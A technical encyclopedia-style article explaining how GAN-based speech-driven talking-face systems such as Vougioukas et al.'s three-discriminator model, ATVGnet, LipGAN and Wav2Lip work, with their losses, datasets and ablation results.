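# Speech-driven talking faces made with generative adversarial networks, and how hard they are to detect

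## The task, and why adversarial training was brought to it

Talking-face generation software takes speech audio and a picture of a person, and produces a video in which that person appears to say the words. The voice can be anyone's, including a synthetic one from a text-to-speech program, so the technique is useful both for dubbing films and for making people appear to say things they never said. Many of the early systems that worked on arbitrary faces relied on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. Newer systems mostly use diffusion models instead.

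### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Portrait animation starts from one still picture and makes the whole face move. *Realistic Speech-Driven Facial Animation with GANs* (Vougioukas, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) describes a network that turns a photograph and an audio clip into a video of a head that speaks, blinks and frowns. Lip-sync editing starts from existing video and changes only the mouth region. Wav2Lip, released with *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020), can match a filmed lecturer's mouth to a translated soundtrack while leaving the head and the room as they were filmed.

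A tool for one of these jobs tends to do the other badly. *ComplexSync* (2026) treats portrait animation as the broader task because it leaves head pose and expression free. That freedom is a problem when editing existing video. According to *EfficientSync* (2026), portrait animation models tend to add head movements and viewpoint shifts that are not in the source video.

In the other two tasks, a real performance drives the face. Video-driven animation copies motion from a second person's filmed face. Face2Face, a 2016 system, transfers the mouth from another video, and *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) contrasts this with its own method, which works out the mouth from sound alone. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's moving head, as when an actor delivers a speech and software replaces the actor's face with a politician's. The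 mouth in a face swap follows someone who really spoke the words, but a speech-driven system must generate the mouth movements without a filmed performance to copy.

### What speech determines about a face

A phoneme is a distinct speech sound, such as the *b* in "bad". A viseme is a visible mouth shape, and several phonemes may share one. *Phoneme-to-viseme mappings* (Bear and Harvey, 2018) gives the standard example of "bad", "pad" and "mad", which most researchers regard as indistinguishable by eye. Researchers have not settled which phonemes share a viseme. Bear and Harvey paired eight published groupings of vowels with fifteen of consonants, tested all 120 combinations in lip-reading software, and found that the choice clearly affected performance. Two people can also make very similar sounds with very different mouth shapes, which Bear and Harvey call a "visual accent".

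This merging makes lip-reading harder but does not harm a synthesis system, which can use the same closed lips for all three words. The problem for synthesis is that one phoneme can take several mouth shapes, because the lips are already moving towards the next sound, an effect phoneticians call coarticulation. *Visual Words for Automatic Lip-Reading* (2014) gives an example that can be checked in a mirror: the mouth is wider open for the *n* in "banana" than for the *n* in "Nottingham", where it is rounder. A lookup table with one mouth picture per phoneme will therefore get some mouth shapes wrong, and a system needs some of the surrounding sound to draw the mouth at any given moment.

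Speech determines lip movement fairly closely because, as Yehia, Kuratate and Vatikiotis-Bateson explain in *Linking facial animation, head motion and speech acoustics*, the motion of the vocal tract shapes the sound and moves the face at the same time. Head movement is more loosely related to speech, mainly through the pitch of the voice. Within one sentence, pitch and head movement can correlate at about 0.8, but the relation nearly disappears when researchers apply one linear model across different utterances. *Naturalistic Head Motion Generation from Speech* (2022) calls the problem one-to-many, since a speaker who repeats the same utterance moves differently each time. Blinks are even more loosely related to speech. Vougioukas and colleagues argue that spontaneous expressions cannot be produced from speech at all, so their network generates them from a stream of random numbers. A wide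 range of head movements and expressions is therefore acceptable for the same recording.

### How sound reaches the network

Digital audio commonly has 16,000 samples a second and video has 25 or 30 frames, so the two have to be aligned. Vougioukas and colleagues add silence to both ends of the clip and cut the raw waveform into overlapping 0.2-second windows, one centred on each video frame. The step from one window to the next is the audio sampling rate divided by the video frame rate. At 16,000 samples and 25 frames a second, the step is 640 samples. Each window holds 3,200 samples, so neighbouring windows share four-fifths of their sound.

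Other systems first convert the waveform into something more compact. Suwajanakorn and colleagues describe the usual method. They even out the volume, then apply a Fourier transform to a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, which gives the power at each frequency. They pass this through 40 filters spaced on the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch, and take logarithms. The results over time form a mel spectrogram, which a network can process much like an image. A discrete cosine transform then reduces each time step to 13 numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Adding a measure of loudness, and then the rate of change of all 14 values, gives the network 28 numbers per step.

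Alignment is also difficult because the mouth often moves before the sound starts. Suwajanakorn and colleagues therefore delayed the network's output, so that it receives some later sound before it produces each mouth shape. Error on held-out video fell from 5.78 with a delay of 50 milliseconds to 4.40 with 200 milliseconds, then rose to 5.09 with 400.

### Three systems without GANs

Video Rewrite, from 1997, reused old footage of a speaker. The program labelled the phonemes in the footage and in the new soundtrack, looked up mouth images for each run of three phonemes, and stitched them into a background video. Matching three phonemes at a time captured much of the coarticulation, but limited footage left many runs without an exact match. With two minutes of film of John F. Kennedy, the program found the correct run only 6% of the time and otherwise used an approximation.

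*Synthesizing Obama* replaced the lookup with learning. Suwajanakorn and colleagues collected 17 hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses, about 1.9 million frames. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, turned the MFCCs into the positions of 18 points around the lips. The program then searched a target video for frames with similar mouths, blended them, sharpened the teeth using a hand-picked reference frame, and laid the result over real footage, re-timed so that the head kept still when the speech paused. The results were photorealistic but depended heavily on the amount of data. Lip-sync still improved noticeably when the training set grew from 7 hours to 14, and few people have that much clean, front-facing video of themselves in public.

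*You said that?* (Chung, Jamaludin and Zisserman, 2017) removed that requirement in the same year. Its model, Speech2Vid, animates a face that was not in its training data. One part of the network encodes a 0.35-second window of sound as a 12-by-35 grid of MFCC values, another encodes a still picture of the person, and a decoder combines the two into a single frame. The model produces the video by sliding the window along the recording, and it runs faster than real time. Chung and his colleagues trained it on about 38 hours of interviews and broadcast news.

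Speech2Vid produced blurry frames, so Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to sharpen them. The face also hardly moved outside the mouth. When Vougioukas and colleagues ran the released model on four datasets, their blink detector found no blinks in the generated videos for any of them. Both defects came largely from how Chung and colleagues scored Speech2Vid during training.

### Why a pixel-by-pixel loss blurs and freezes faces

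Speech2Vid is trained to minimize the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between each generated pixel and the corresponding pixel of the real frame. This works when each input has only one correct output.

Suppose a pixel in the middle of an eye has a brightness of 40 when the eye is open and 180 when the lid covers it. The eye is open in 90% of real frames, and nothing in the speech reveals when it will close. A network that always outputs 40 is off by 140 in one frame out of ten, an average error of 14. A network that closes the eye as often as a real person does, but at random moments, disagrees with the recording in 18% of frames, an average error of 25.2. The blinking face is more lifelike but has nearly twice the error, so training to minimise this error pushes the network towards never blinking.

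Blur comes from the same arithmetic with more than two outcomes. For example, a pixel between the lips might have a 35% chance of showing the dark inside of the mouth (brightness 30), a 25% chance of showing lip (130), and a 40% chance of showing teeth (220).

| Network's output | Average L1 error |
|---|---|
| 30 (dark mouth) | 101 |
| 130 (lip) | 71 |
| 220 (teeth) | 89 |

The best output is the mid-tone, although it is correct only a quarter of the time. Neighbouring pixels also settle on their own mid-tones, which blurs the edges of the teeth. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* that, in general, L1 is lowest at the median of the plausible values. Squared error (L2) is lowest at their mean, which usually blurs more. For the eye pixel, the mean is 54, which produces a faint eyelid in every frame.

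When Vougioukas and colleagues trained their network without its adversarial terms, the faces blinked 0.02 times a second, or once every 50 seconds. The real speakers in the same dataset blinked 0.39 times a second.

### The adversarial alternative

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two networks together. The generator turns random noise into a sample, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who both improve because they compete.

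A talking face must also fit a particular person and a particular recording, so the networks need those as inputs, which researchers call conditioning. In the conditional form that Isola and colleagues use, the objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x, G(x,z))\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is the condition (the picture and the speech), *y* is matching real video, *z* is random noise, and 𝔼 is an average over examples. The expression is high when the discriminator *D* gives real video a probability near 1 and the generator *G*'s output a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting *D* to raise the value and adjusting *G* to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, where generated samples have the same distribution as real ones and *D* outputs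 ½ for everything. Real networks have no such guarantee, and a generator trained too far ahead of the discriminator can collapse into producing a handful of outputs.

This formula doesn't compare a generated frame with any specific recording. The generator isn't penalized for a blink half a second early if real people blink like that, but a smear where teeth should be is an easy sign of a fake. Conditioning the discriminator on the input matters just as much. When Isola and colleagues hid the input from the discriminator, their generator produced nearly the same picture whatever they fed it. They got their best results by adding an L1 term to the adversarial one. When online workers had to pick out the fake, aerial photographs generated with L1 alone passed as real in 0.8% of trials, compared with 18.9% for those generated with both terms.

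However, a discriminator can only correct faults that appear in its input. An open eye looks normal in any single frame, and when Vougioukas and colleagues built a comparison system with a frame-by-frame discriminator, its faces still blinked only 0.04 times a second. This is one reason their full system has three discriminators.

Diffusion models produce sharp and varied output in a different way. A network learns to remove noise from corrupted images, then generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. *Talking Head Generation via AU-Guided Landmark Prediction* (2025) credits these models with more stable training and better coverage of subtle lip and expression changes, but *READ* (2025) notes that they are slow to generate output.

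### The speech datasets

Five video datasets recur in this literature. The training hours below are those that Vougioukas and colleagues used, except the LRS2 figure, which comes from Prajwal and colleagues.

| Dataset | Content | Training hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRID | 33 speakers, 1,000 six-word phrases each, from a small fixed vocabulary | 26.4 |
| TCD-TIMIT | 59 speakers, about 100 phonetically rich sentences each | 9.1 |
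| CREMA-D | 91 actors, 12 sentences, repeated with different emotions and intensities | 9.7 |
| LRW | Single words cut from broadcast television | 36.3 (near-frontal faces only) |
| LRS2 | Whole sentences from broadcast television | about 29 |

Models trained on CREMA-D show a wider range of expressions because the actors in its recordings did. Prajwal and colleagues argue that a small vocabulary such as GRID's keeps a model from learning the full variety of ways sounds map to mouth shapes, and they trained Wav2Lip on LRS2 alone. Because GRID consists of short scripted phrases, a good score on it is weak evidence about how a system will handle ordinary speech.

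## A GAN that animates a still picture from speech

Konstantinos Vougioukas, Stavros Petridis and Maja Pantic at Imperial College London built a GAN that turns one photograph and a speech recording into video of a whole speaking face. They also retrained it with each part removed, which gives unusually direct evidence of what the parts do. The first version, described in *End-to-End Speech-Driven Facial Animation with Temporal GANs* (Vougioukas, Petridis and Pantic, 2018), trained a generator against two discriminators. They presented it as the first method to make realistic videos of arbitrary people directly from the raw sound wave. The second version (Vougioukas et al., 2019) adds a third discriminator that checks whether the lips match the sound.

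### How the generator draws a frame

The 2019 generator draws each video frame from 394 numbers. Of these, 128 describe the person, 256 describe the speech, and 10 add random variation for movements that speech does not determine, such as blinks.

A six-layer convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image, condenses the 96-by-128-pixel photograph into the 128 numbers. When Vougioukas and colleagues plotted these numbers for 1,250 random GRID images, pictures of the same speaker were close together and men were separated from women, although the training objective does not use names or genders.

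The program cuts the speech recording into overlapping 0.2-second windows, one centred on each video frame. At 25 frames a second, each window covers the 40 milliseconds the frame is on screen, plus 80 milliseconds on either side.

A second convolutional network processes each window as a raw waveform, with no mel filters or MFCCs. In the released code, *Speech-Driven Animation*, its first filters cover 5 milliseconds of sound and move in steps of 1 millisecond. A recurrent layer then turns the network's output into the 256 numbers. This layer passes information only forwards in time, so it can use everything the speaker has said so far but only 80 milliseconds of what comes next. Suwajanakorn and colleagues got their lowest error with a 200-millisecond delay, though for a single speaker and with a very different system.

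Speech2Vid has no memory of earlier frames. Chung and colleagues left it out, arguing that mouth shape depends only on the current phoneme, which a 0.35-second window captures. This argument is weaker for pauses, when a speaker's lips may be closed, parted or still settling after the last word. A network that draws each frame separately cannot hold one of these positions from one frame to the next. Vougioukas and colleagues found that frame-by-frame systems jittered, most of all in silent passages, probably for this reason.

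The last 10 numbers start as random values drawn independently for each frame, but a blink in GRID lasts about ten frames. A small recurrent layer therefore turns the values into noise that is correlated across frames, so that an eyelid can close and reopen over several frames. The paper gives the random values a variance of 0.6, or a standard deviation of about 0.77. The released code uses 0.33, so it may not exactly reproduce the blinking that the paper measured.

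The noise does not depend on the sound, so a face driven by silent audio keeps blinking while its lips form no words. If the person in the photograph is smiling, the smile fades to a neutral expression over several frames.

A decoder then expands the 394 numbers into an image with 36,864 colour values. The 394 numbers can't hold the detail of a particular face, so skip connections pass intermediate results from the photograph's encoder straight to the matching layers of the decoder. Without these connections, the generated frames did not resemble the person. Speech2Vid also has skip connections, but when Chung and colleagues connected the earliest layers, the output stayed so close to the photograph that the mouth could not take all the shapes it needed.

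### What the three discriminators check

The frame discriminator receives the original photograph and a single frame picked at random from the video, and estimates whether the frame is real. Blurred teeth are one clue that it is fake. The photograph also lets the discriminator check whether the face still looks like the original person.

The sequence discriminator receives the whole video. Its filters span several frames and detect short movements, which a recurrent layer combines into one score. Real speakers in GRID blink 1.18 times on average in a three-second clip, so a generator whose faces never blink is easy to detect over many clips, even if every frame looks fine.

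In the 2018 version, the sequence discriminator also received the audio and had to judge both natural movement and lip-sync. But a discriminator is trained only to separate real from fake, and it can use any reliable difference to do so. If unblinking eyes are enough to identify the fakes, training does little to make it compare the lips with the audio. Vougioukas and colleagues concluded that one discriminator could not guarantee both natural movement and lip-sync, so they used a separate discriminator for each.

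The new synchronisation discriminator receives 0.2 seconds of video and 0.2 seconds of sound. One network encodes the video, another encodes the sound, and a final layer uses the distance between the two codes to classify the pair as in or out of sync.

Splitting the work is not enough to make this discriminator check timing. If all of its negative examples came from the generator, it could still reject them for a visual flaw and ignore the sound. Vougioukas and colleagues therefore also train it on real video with the soundtrack shifted in time. The picture quality in these pairs is the same as in correctly matched real video, so only the timing can tell them apart. The training objective is

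$$\mathcal{L}_{sync} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(p_{in})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(p_{out}))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(p_{f}))\big]$$

where *p*<sub>in</sub> is real video with its own sound, *p*<sub>out</sub> is real video with shifted sound, and *p*<sub>f</sub> is generated video with the sound that drove it. The two halves give the negative examples the same total weight as the positive ones.

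The synchronisation discriminator receives only the lower half of the face. The eyes and eyebrows are irrelevant to whether the lips match the sound, so including them could only make its task harder. The discriminator keeps training alongside the generator, unlike the frozen network that Prajwal and colleagues later used for Wav2Lip.

### The losses and their weights

The generator trains on all three discriminators and an L1 loss:

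$$\min_G \max_D \;\; 1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{img} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{sync} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{seq} + 600\,\mathcal{L}_{L1}$$

The frame term (img) and the sequence term (seq) have the standard conditional GAN form. The L1 term adds up the differences between the generated frame *G* and the real frame *F*, but only over the lower half of an image of width *W* and height *H*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \sum_{p \,\in\, [0,W]\times[H/2,\,H]} |F_p - G_p|$$

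The L1 loss covers only the lower half of the face, where the mouth should match the recording because speech largely determines its shape. An L1 loss on the eyes would push the network towards never blinking. Only the discriminators train the eyes and forehead, and they don't penalize a blink that comes at a plausible moment.

Vougioukas and colleagues chose the weight of 600 so that the weighted L1 loss would be about three times as large as the adversarial losses combined. Although the system is a GAN, most of its training objective is therefore pixel matching around the mouth. The weight is much larger than three because the raw losses are on different scales.

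The sequence and synchronisation discriminators have a learning rate one tenth of the generator's, because training can become unstable if a discriminator gets too much better than the generator. Training takes about a week on one graphics card.

| | 2018 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sound per video frame | 0.16 s | 0.2 s |
| Numbers describing the person | 50 | 128 |
| Discriminators | Frame, sequence | Frame, sequence, synchronisation |
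| Weight on the L1 loss | 400 | 600 |
| Training stops when this no longer improves | Similarity to the real frames | Lip-sync |
| Training data | GRID, TCD-TIMIT | GRID, TCD-TIMIT, CREMA-D, LRW |

The change in the stopping rule may matter more than it seems. The 2018 rule used a measure of similarity to the real frames, which penalises every blink that does not match one in the recording, so it favoured the stage of training that produced the stillest faces.

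### Removing one part at a time

Vougioukas and colleagues trained the complete 2019 system on GRID, along with five versions that each lacked one or more of its losses. The first row of the table is for real video, as a comparison.

| Version | PSNR | Sharpness (CPBD) | Lip-reading word error | Blinks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | – | 0.276 | 21.76% | 0.39 |
| Full system | 27.1 | 0.268 | 23.1% | 0.45 |
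| L1 loss only, no discriminators | 28.5 | 0.210 | 26.6% | 0.02 |
| Without the L1 loss | 26.5 | 0.270 | 56.4% | 0.41 |
| Without the frame discriminator | 26.5 | 0.252 | 23.2% | 0.16 |
| Without the synchronisation discriminator | 27.5 | 0.263 | 27.8% | 0.21 |
| Without the sequence discriminator | 27.6 | 0.259 | 27.0% | 0.03 |

PSNR measures how closely the pixels match the real recording, and higher is better. Word error is the share of words that LipNet, a lip-reading program, gets wrong. LipNet gets 21.76% of words wrong even on real video, so that is the practical target, and the full system comes within 1.4 percentage points of it.

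Removing the L1 loss does by far the most damage to the mouth movements. With adversarial training alone, the faces are still sharp and blink at a normal rate, but their mouths move incorrectly, and LipNet misreads more than half of the words. PSNR barely reflects this failure, falling by only 0.6 decibels.

Training with L1 alone, by contrast, gives the best PSNR in the table but the blurriest frames and almost no blinking. Vougioukas and colleagues suggest that the full system has a lower PSNR because its blinks and head movements differ from those in the recording. But when they measured PSNR on just the lower half of the face, the gap of about 1.4 decibels shrank by only 0.3, so blinks cannot account for most of it.

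The sequence discriminator produces nearly all of the blinking. It and the synchronisation discriminator also improve the mouth movements, because removing either one raises the word error by about four points. Removing the frame discriminator leaves the word error unchanged, but it makes the frames somewhat less sharp and the face less like the person in the photograph, as measured by face-recognition software.

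Other results are harder to explain. The blink rate fell by half without the synchronisation discriminator, even though that discriminator never receives the eyes. The paper gives one figure for each version and no spread across repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be chance. The blink detector also missed a fifth of the blinks in 50 hand-labelled videos, though it raised no false alarms.

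The recurrent generator seems to matter more for lip accuracy than the discriminators do. In 2018, Vougioukas and colleagues compared their system with a GAN that draws each frame separately and trains on an L1 loss and a frame discriminator. That GAN had a word error rate of 37.2%. Their recurrent generator, trained with the same two kinds of loss, lowered the rate to 27.9%, and adding the sequence discriminator lowered it to 25.4%. In a survey of 30 people, participants preferred the complete system's videos to the frame-by-frame ones nearly four times out of five.

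### ATVGnet: from sound to landmarks to pixels

*Hierarchical Cross-Modal Talking Face Generation with Dynamic Pixel-Wise Loss* (Chen, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) describes ATVGnet, a different system for the same task. It first uses the sound to predict facial landmarks, which are points that mark the outlines of features such as the lips, eyes and jaw. A second network then draws the video frames from the landmarks and the photograph.

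Chen and colleagues added the extra step because training videos contain much that cannot be predicted from the sound, such as camera angles and head movements. A network that goes straight from sound to pixels may learn accidental links between the two. Landmarks leave out most of the irrelevant detail, and Chen and colleagues compress them further by describing each face shape as a combination of the main ways in which shapes vary across the training data. They found that this reduced the influence of head movement.

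The two networks train separately. The image network trains on landmarks from real video, so errors in the first network do not affect its training. When the finished system animates a picture, the image network instead receives the landmarks that the first network predicts.

ATVGnet does not redraw the whole picture. For each pixel, it produces a new colour *m* and a mask value α between 0 and 1, and mixes the new colour with the photograph *i*:

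$$\hat{v} = \alpha\, m + (1 - \alpha)\, i$$

A pixel with an α of 0 is copied from the photograph, and one with an α of 0.3 is 30% new colour and 70% photograph. In practice the mask is high around the mouth, jaw and cheeks and low over the hair and background, which keeps the background from flickering.

The same mask sets how much each pixel counts in the L1 loss. The weight is α + 0.5, so a pixel at the centre of the mouth can count three times as much as one in the background. Chen and colleagues stop the training signal from changing the mask through this weight, since the network could otherwise reduce its loss just by lowering α.

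The discriminator scores whether the whole sequence is real and estimates the facial landmarks in each frame. If the lips in a generated frame are in the wrong place, the generator receives that error directly, with extra weight on the lip region.

Chen and colleagues also tested the image network alone by feeding it real landmarks and removing one part at a time. They measured the average distance between landmarks in the generated and real frames. On GRID, the distance was 0.70 for the complete network, 1.10 without the mask, and 0.73 without landmark estimation in the discriminator, so the more elaborate discriminator contributed little. When the landmarks came from the sound, as they do in actual use, the distance was 1.29. Much of the error therefore arises in the step from sound to landmarks, and a better image network would not remove it.

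The researchers tried building each frame on the previous generated frame instead of the photograph, but errors accumulated until they overwhelmed the original picture.

*What comprises a good talking-head video generation?* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2020), a survey with the same first author as the ATVGnet paper, says that using a mask to mix the photograph with the new frame works poorly when the head moves, because the two no longer line up. The ATVGnet paper leaves unconscious head movements and expressions to future work. In a later comparison, *AnyoneNet* (2021) notes that ATVGnet crops the picture to the face, ignores head pose, and produces large but often unnatural lip movements.

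### How the systems compare

Vougioukas and colleagues ran their own system, a frame-by-frame GAN, and the released ATVGnet and Speech2Vid models on LRW, a dataset of single words spoken on television. The sync confidence scores come from SyncNet, a 2016 network that measures how well lip movement matches speech.

| System | PSNR | Sharpness (CPBD) | Sync confidence | Blinks per second | Blink length |
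|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-discriminator GAN | 23.1 | 0.260 | 7.4 | 0.52 | 0.28 s |
| Frame-by-frame GAN | 22.9 | 0.218 | 6.0 | 0.42 | 0.13 s |
| Speech2Vid | 22.3 | 0.199 | 6.2 | 0 | – |
| ATVGnet | 20.1 | 0.189 | 7.0 | 0 | – |

Real speakers in LRW blink 0.53 times a second, for 0.32 seconds at a time. The frame-by-frame GAN produces close to the right number of blinks, but they last only about three frames and have no continuity. ATVGnet's lip-sync is nearly as good as the three-discriminator system's, but the rest of the face does not move, probably because the mask concentrates on the mouth.

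The PSNR column is less reliable. In their own tests on LRW, Chen and colleagues measured 30.9 for ATVGnet, about ten points above its score in the column, and 29.9 for Speech2Vid, which reverses the order of the two systems. Each team ranked its own system first. Such scores depend on how researchers crop and prepare the video, so they cannot be compared across papers.

On GRID, the word error rate was 23.1% for the three-discriminator system, 36.4% for the frame-by-frame GAN and 58.2% for Speech2Vid. The last figure exaggerates the difference between the designs, because Vougioukas and colleagues trained their own system on GRID, while the released Speech2Vid model was trained on interviews and news broadcasts.

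### Speed and limits

The three-discriminator system generates a frame in 7 milliseconds on a graphics card. Live video at 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds per frame, so the system is fast enough, although it would have to wait for the 80 milliseconds of sound that follow each frame. A three-second clip takes half a second on a graphics card and 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. ATVGnet produces 34.5 frames a second, or one every 29 milliseconds.

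The system works only on well-aligned frontal faces. The released code rotates, scales and shifts the photograph to put the eyes and nose in standard positions. For training on LRW, Vougioukas and colleagues kept only faces turned or tilted by less than 10 degrees.

The output is also very small, at 96 by 128 pixels. Viewers in the researchers' own online test labelled only 52% of clips correctly as real or fake, but frames of that size leave little detail to inspect. *SPACE* (2022) produces frames of 512 by 512, with about 21 times as many pixels, but *ATL-Diff* (2025), a diffusion system, still resizes its videos to 128 by 128.

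Training clips averaged about one to four seconds, depending on the dataset. *From Pixels to Portraits* (2023) warns that a system can do well on short benchmark clips but do badly on longer ones. The 2019 experiments did not test for this.

Small datasets may have hurt the lip-sync as well. Sync confidence was 7.4 on GRID and LRW but 5.5 on TCD-TIMIT and CREMA-D, which have less than 10 hours of training video each. Vougioukas and colleagues blame the shortage of data, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because real CREMA-D video also scores lower than real LRW video. Stypułkowski, Vougioukas and colleagues (2023) measured both the same way in *Diffused Heads* and got 5.14 for CREMA-D and 5.83 for LRW.

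The two papers also conflict on head movement. The 2019 paper lists it among the spontaneous gestures that the GAN produces. Stypułkowski and colleagues, who included all three of the GAN's creators, wrote four years later that the same system produced heavily cropped faces without any head movements.

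## Training the mouth against a frozen lip-sync judge

Dubbing a film calls for lip-sync editing, which changes only the mouth. Researchers based mainly at IIIT Hyderabad in India built two influential systems for this task, LipGAN in 2019 and Wav2Lip in 2020. The two generators are very similar, and Wav2Lip's lip movements are much more accurate mainly because of the network that checks lip-sync during training. LipGAN uses a discriminator that trains alongside the generator, while Wav2Lip uses a network already trained on real video and kept frozen.

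### Masking the mouth and keeping the pose

*Towards Automatic Face-to-Face Translation* (Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) describes LipGAN as the last step of a translation pipeline. Other programs transcribe a speaker's English, translate it into Hindi and synthesise the Hindi in a similar voice. LipGAN then redraws the mouth to match the Hindi speech.

LipGAN's generator is a modified version of Speech2Vid. In training, Speech2Vid received a picture of a person in one pose and had to reproduce a video frame in another, with no information about the target pose. LipGAN's generator receives two pictures along with the sound. One is the frame it has to reproduce, with the lower half of the face masked so that the picture shows the position of the head but not the mouth. The other is a frame of the same person from a different moment, which shows what the lower face looks like.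 Stacked, they form a 96-by-96-pixel image with six colour channels instead of three. The network combines this with 350 milliseconds of sound and fills in the masked half.

During training, the second picture, called the reference frame, must come from a different moment in the video. If it were the target frame, the generator could copy the mouth without using the sound. In editing, the new speech differs from the filmed speech, so the current frame has no correct mouth to copy. The program can therefore use that frame twice, once whole and once masked. Both pictures then have the same head pose, so the generator does not need to change it, and the program can paste the result back into the frame.

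LipGAN's discriminator encodes a single frame and the sound separately, then measures the distance between the two codes. It trains on generated frames, real frames with the right sound, and real frames with the wrong sound. The last group, like the time-shifted pairs that Vougioukas and colleagues used, is meant to make the discriminator compare the lips with the sound.

Twenty people rated LipGAN's lip-sync at 3.68 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.95 for Speech2Vid. In a separate test of the translation pipeline, adding LipGAN to manually dubbed videos raised the overall experience rating from 4.18 to 4.55.

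### How SyncNet compares lips with sound

Wav2Lip checks lip-sync with a modified version of the SyncNet network. *Out of time* (Chung and Zisserman, 2016) introduced SyncNet to find timing errors in television broadcasts, where sound and picture can drift apart by several hundred milliseconds.

SyncNet has two encoders. One receives five consecutive greyscale images of the mouth, which cover 0.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. The other receives the MFCCs for 0.2 seconds of sound. Each encoder outputs an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and training makes the two embeddings similar when the lips and the sound belong together.

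Chung and Zisserman avoided hand-made labels by taking several hundred hours of BBC video and assuming that most of it was in sync. A matched pair is a short piece of video with its own sound, and a mismatched pair is the same video with sound from up to two seconds earlier or later. Because both sounds come from the same clip, the network cannot separate the pairs by recognising the voice. Some of the footage was dubbed or out of sync, so they trained the network once, used it to discard supposedly matched pairs with large distances, and trained it again.

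The training loss for *N* pairs is

$$E = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_n\, d_n^2 + (1-y_n)\max(m-d_n,\,0)^2\Big]$$

where *d* is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings, *y* is 1 for a matched pair and 0 for a mismatched one, and *m* is a fixed margin. A matched pair adds to the loss whenever its embeddings are apart. A mismatched pair adds to the loss only if its embeddings are closer than the margin. With a margin of 2, for example, a mismatched pair at a distance of 0.5 contributes 1.5² = 2.25 to the sum, and one at a distance of 3 contributes nothing.

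SyncNet estimates the timing error in a finished video by comparing a piece of video with all the sound within one second on either side and choosing the offset with the smallest distance. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest one, so it is high when one offset fits much better than the rest and near zero when the lips and sound are unrelated.

In 81% of cases, the offset estimated from a single 0.2-second sample was close enough that people could not notice the error. Averaging over a whole clip raised this to more than 99%. Some samples contain no speech, so they give the network nothing to align. The lower accuracy on single samples matters for training a generator because the training signal comes from individual short windows, not whole clips.

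### Why LipGAN's lips were inaccurate

LipGAN worked well on still photographs but left parts of ordinary videos visibly out of sync. Prajwal and colleagues traced this to both of its training losses.

The first is the L1 loss, which covers the whole face crop. The lips take up less than 4% of that area. If the error is spread evenly, halving it in the lips lowers the total by less than 2%, while improving the rest of the picture can lower it much more. LipGAN's generator started to reshape the lips only around the 11th of its 20 passes through the training data.

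The discriminator was supposed to make up for this, but on LRS2 test video it classified pairs of audio and video as in or out of sync with only about 56% accuracy, when guessing would get about half right. The "lip-sync expert" that Prajwal and colleagues trained to replace it reached about 91%.

### The sync expert's score and loss

The sync expert is deeper than SyncNet and uses colour images. It also replaces the distance with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the video embedding *v* and the speech embedding *s*:

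$$P_{sync} = \frac{v \cdot s}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

Embeddings of (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The last step of each encoder sets negative numbers to zero, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1. Prajwal and colleagues treat this value as the probability that the pair is in sync. They trained the network on real video from LRS2 and then froze it.

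Wav2Lip's generator draws each frame separately, but the sync expert needs five. During training, the generator draws five consecutive frames, and the sync expert scores their lower halves against the sound. The generator's loss for that window is −ln(*P*), which is 0.105 when *P* is 0.9 and 0.693 when *P* is 0.5, so the loss is 6.6 times as large for the less convincing mouth. The sync expert's weights are frozen, but the training program can still calculate how changing each generated pixel would raise or lower the score, and it adjusts the generator to raise it.

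The complete loss is

$$L_{total} = 0.90\,L_{recon} + 0.03\,E_{sync} + 0.07\,L_{gen}$$

where *L<sub>recon</sub>* is the L1 loss, *E<sub>sync</sub>* is the average of −log(*P*), and *L<sub>gen</sub>* comes from a separate discriminator for image quality. A window with *P* = 0.5 adds 0.021 to the total, and one with *P* = 0.9 adds 0.003. The three losses are on different scales, so the weights alone do not show how much each one influences the generator.

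Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attention-Based Lip Audio-Visual Synthesis for Talking Face Generation in the Wild* that the sync loss has a weight of zero until its value on held-out video falls to 0.75, which corresponds to a *P* of about 0.47. When they retrained Wav2Lip, the loss almost never fell that far, so they had to switch the weight on by hand.

### Why freezing matters

Prajwal and colleagues tested sync experts that receive one, three or five frames. They tested each one twice, once frozen and once with continued training (fine-tuning) on the generator's output. The fine-tuned single-frame version is LipGAN's discriminator. The last column gives the average SyncNet distance (LSE-D) for the resulting videos, where lower is better.

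| Frames | Training on generated faces | Accuracy on real pairs | LSE-D of the generator's videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned (LipGAN) | 55.6% | 10.33 |
| 1 | Frozen | 79.3% | 8.58 |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | 72.3% | 10.14 |
| 3 | Frozen | 87.4% | 7.23 |
| 5 | Fine-tuned | 73.6% | 9.95 |
| 5 | Frozen | 91.6% | 6.39 |

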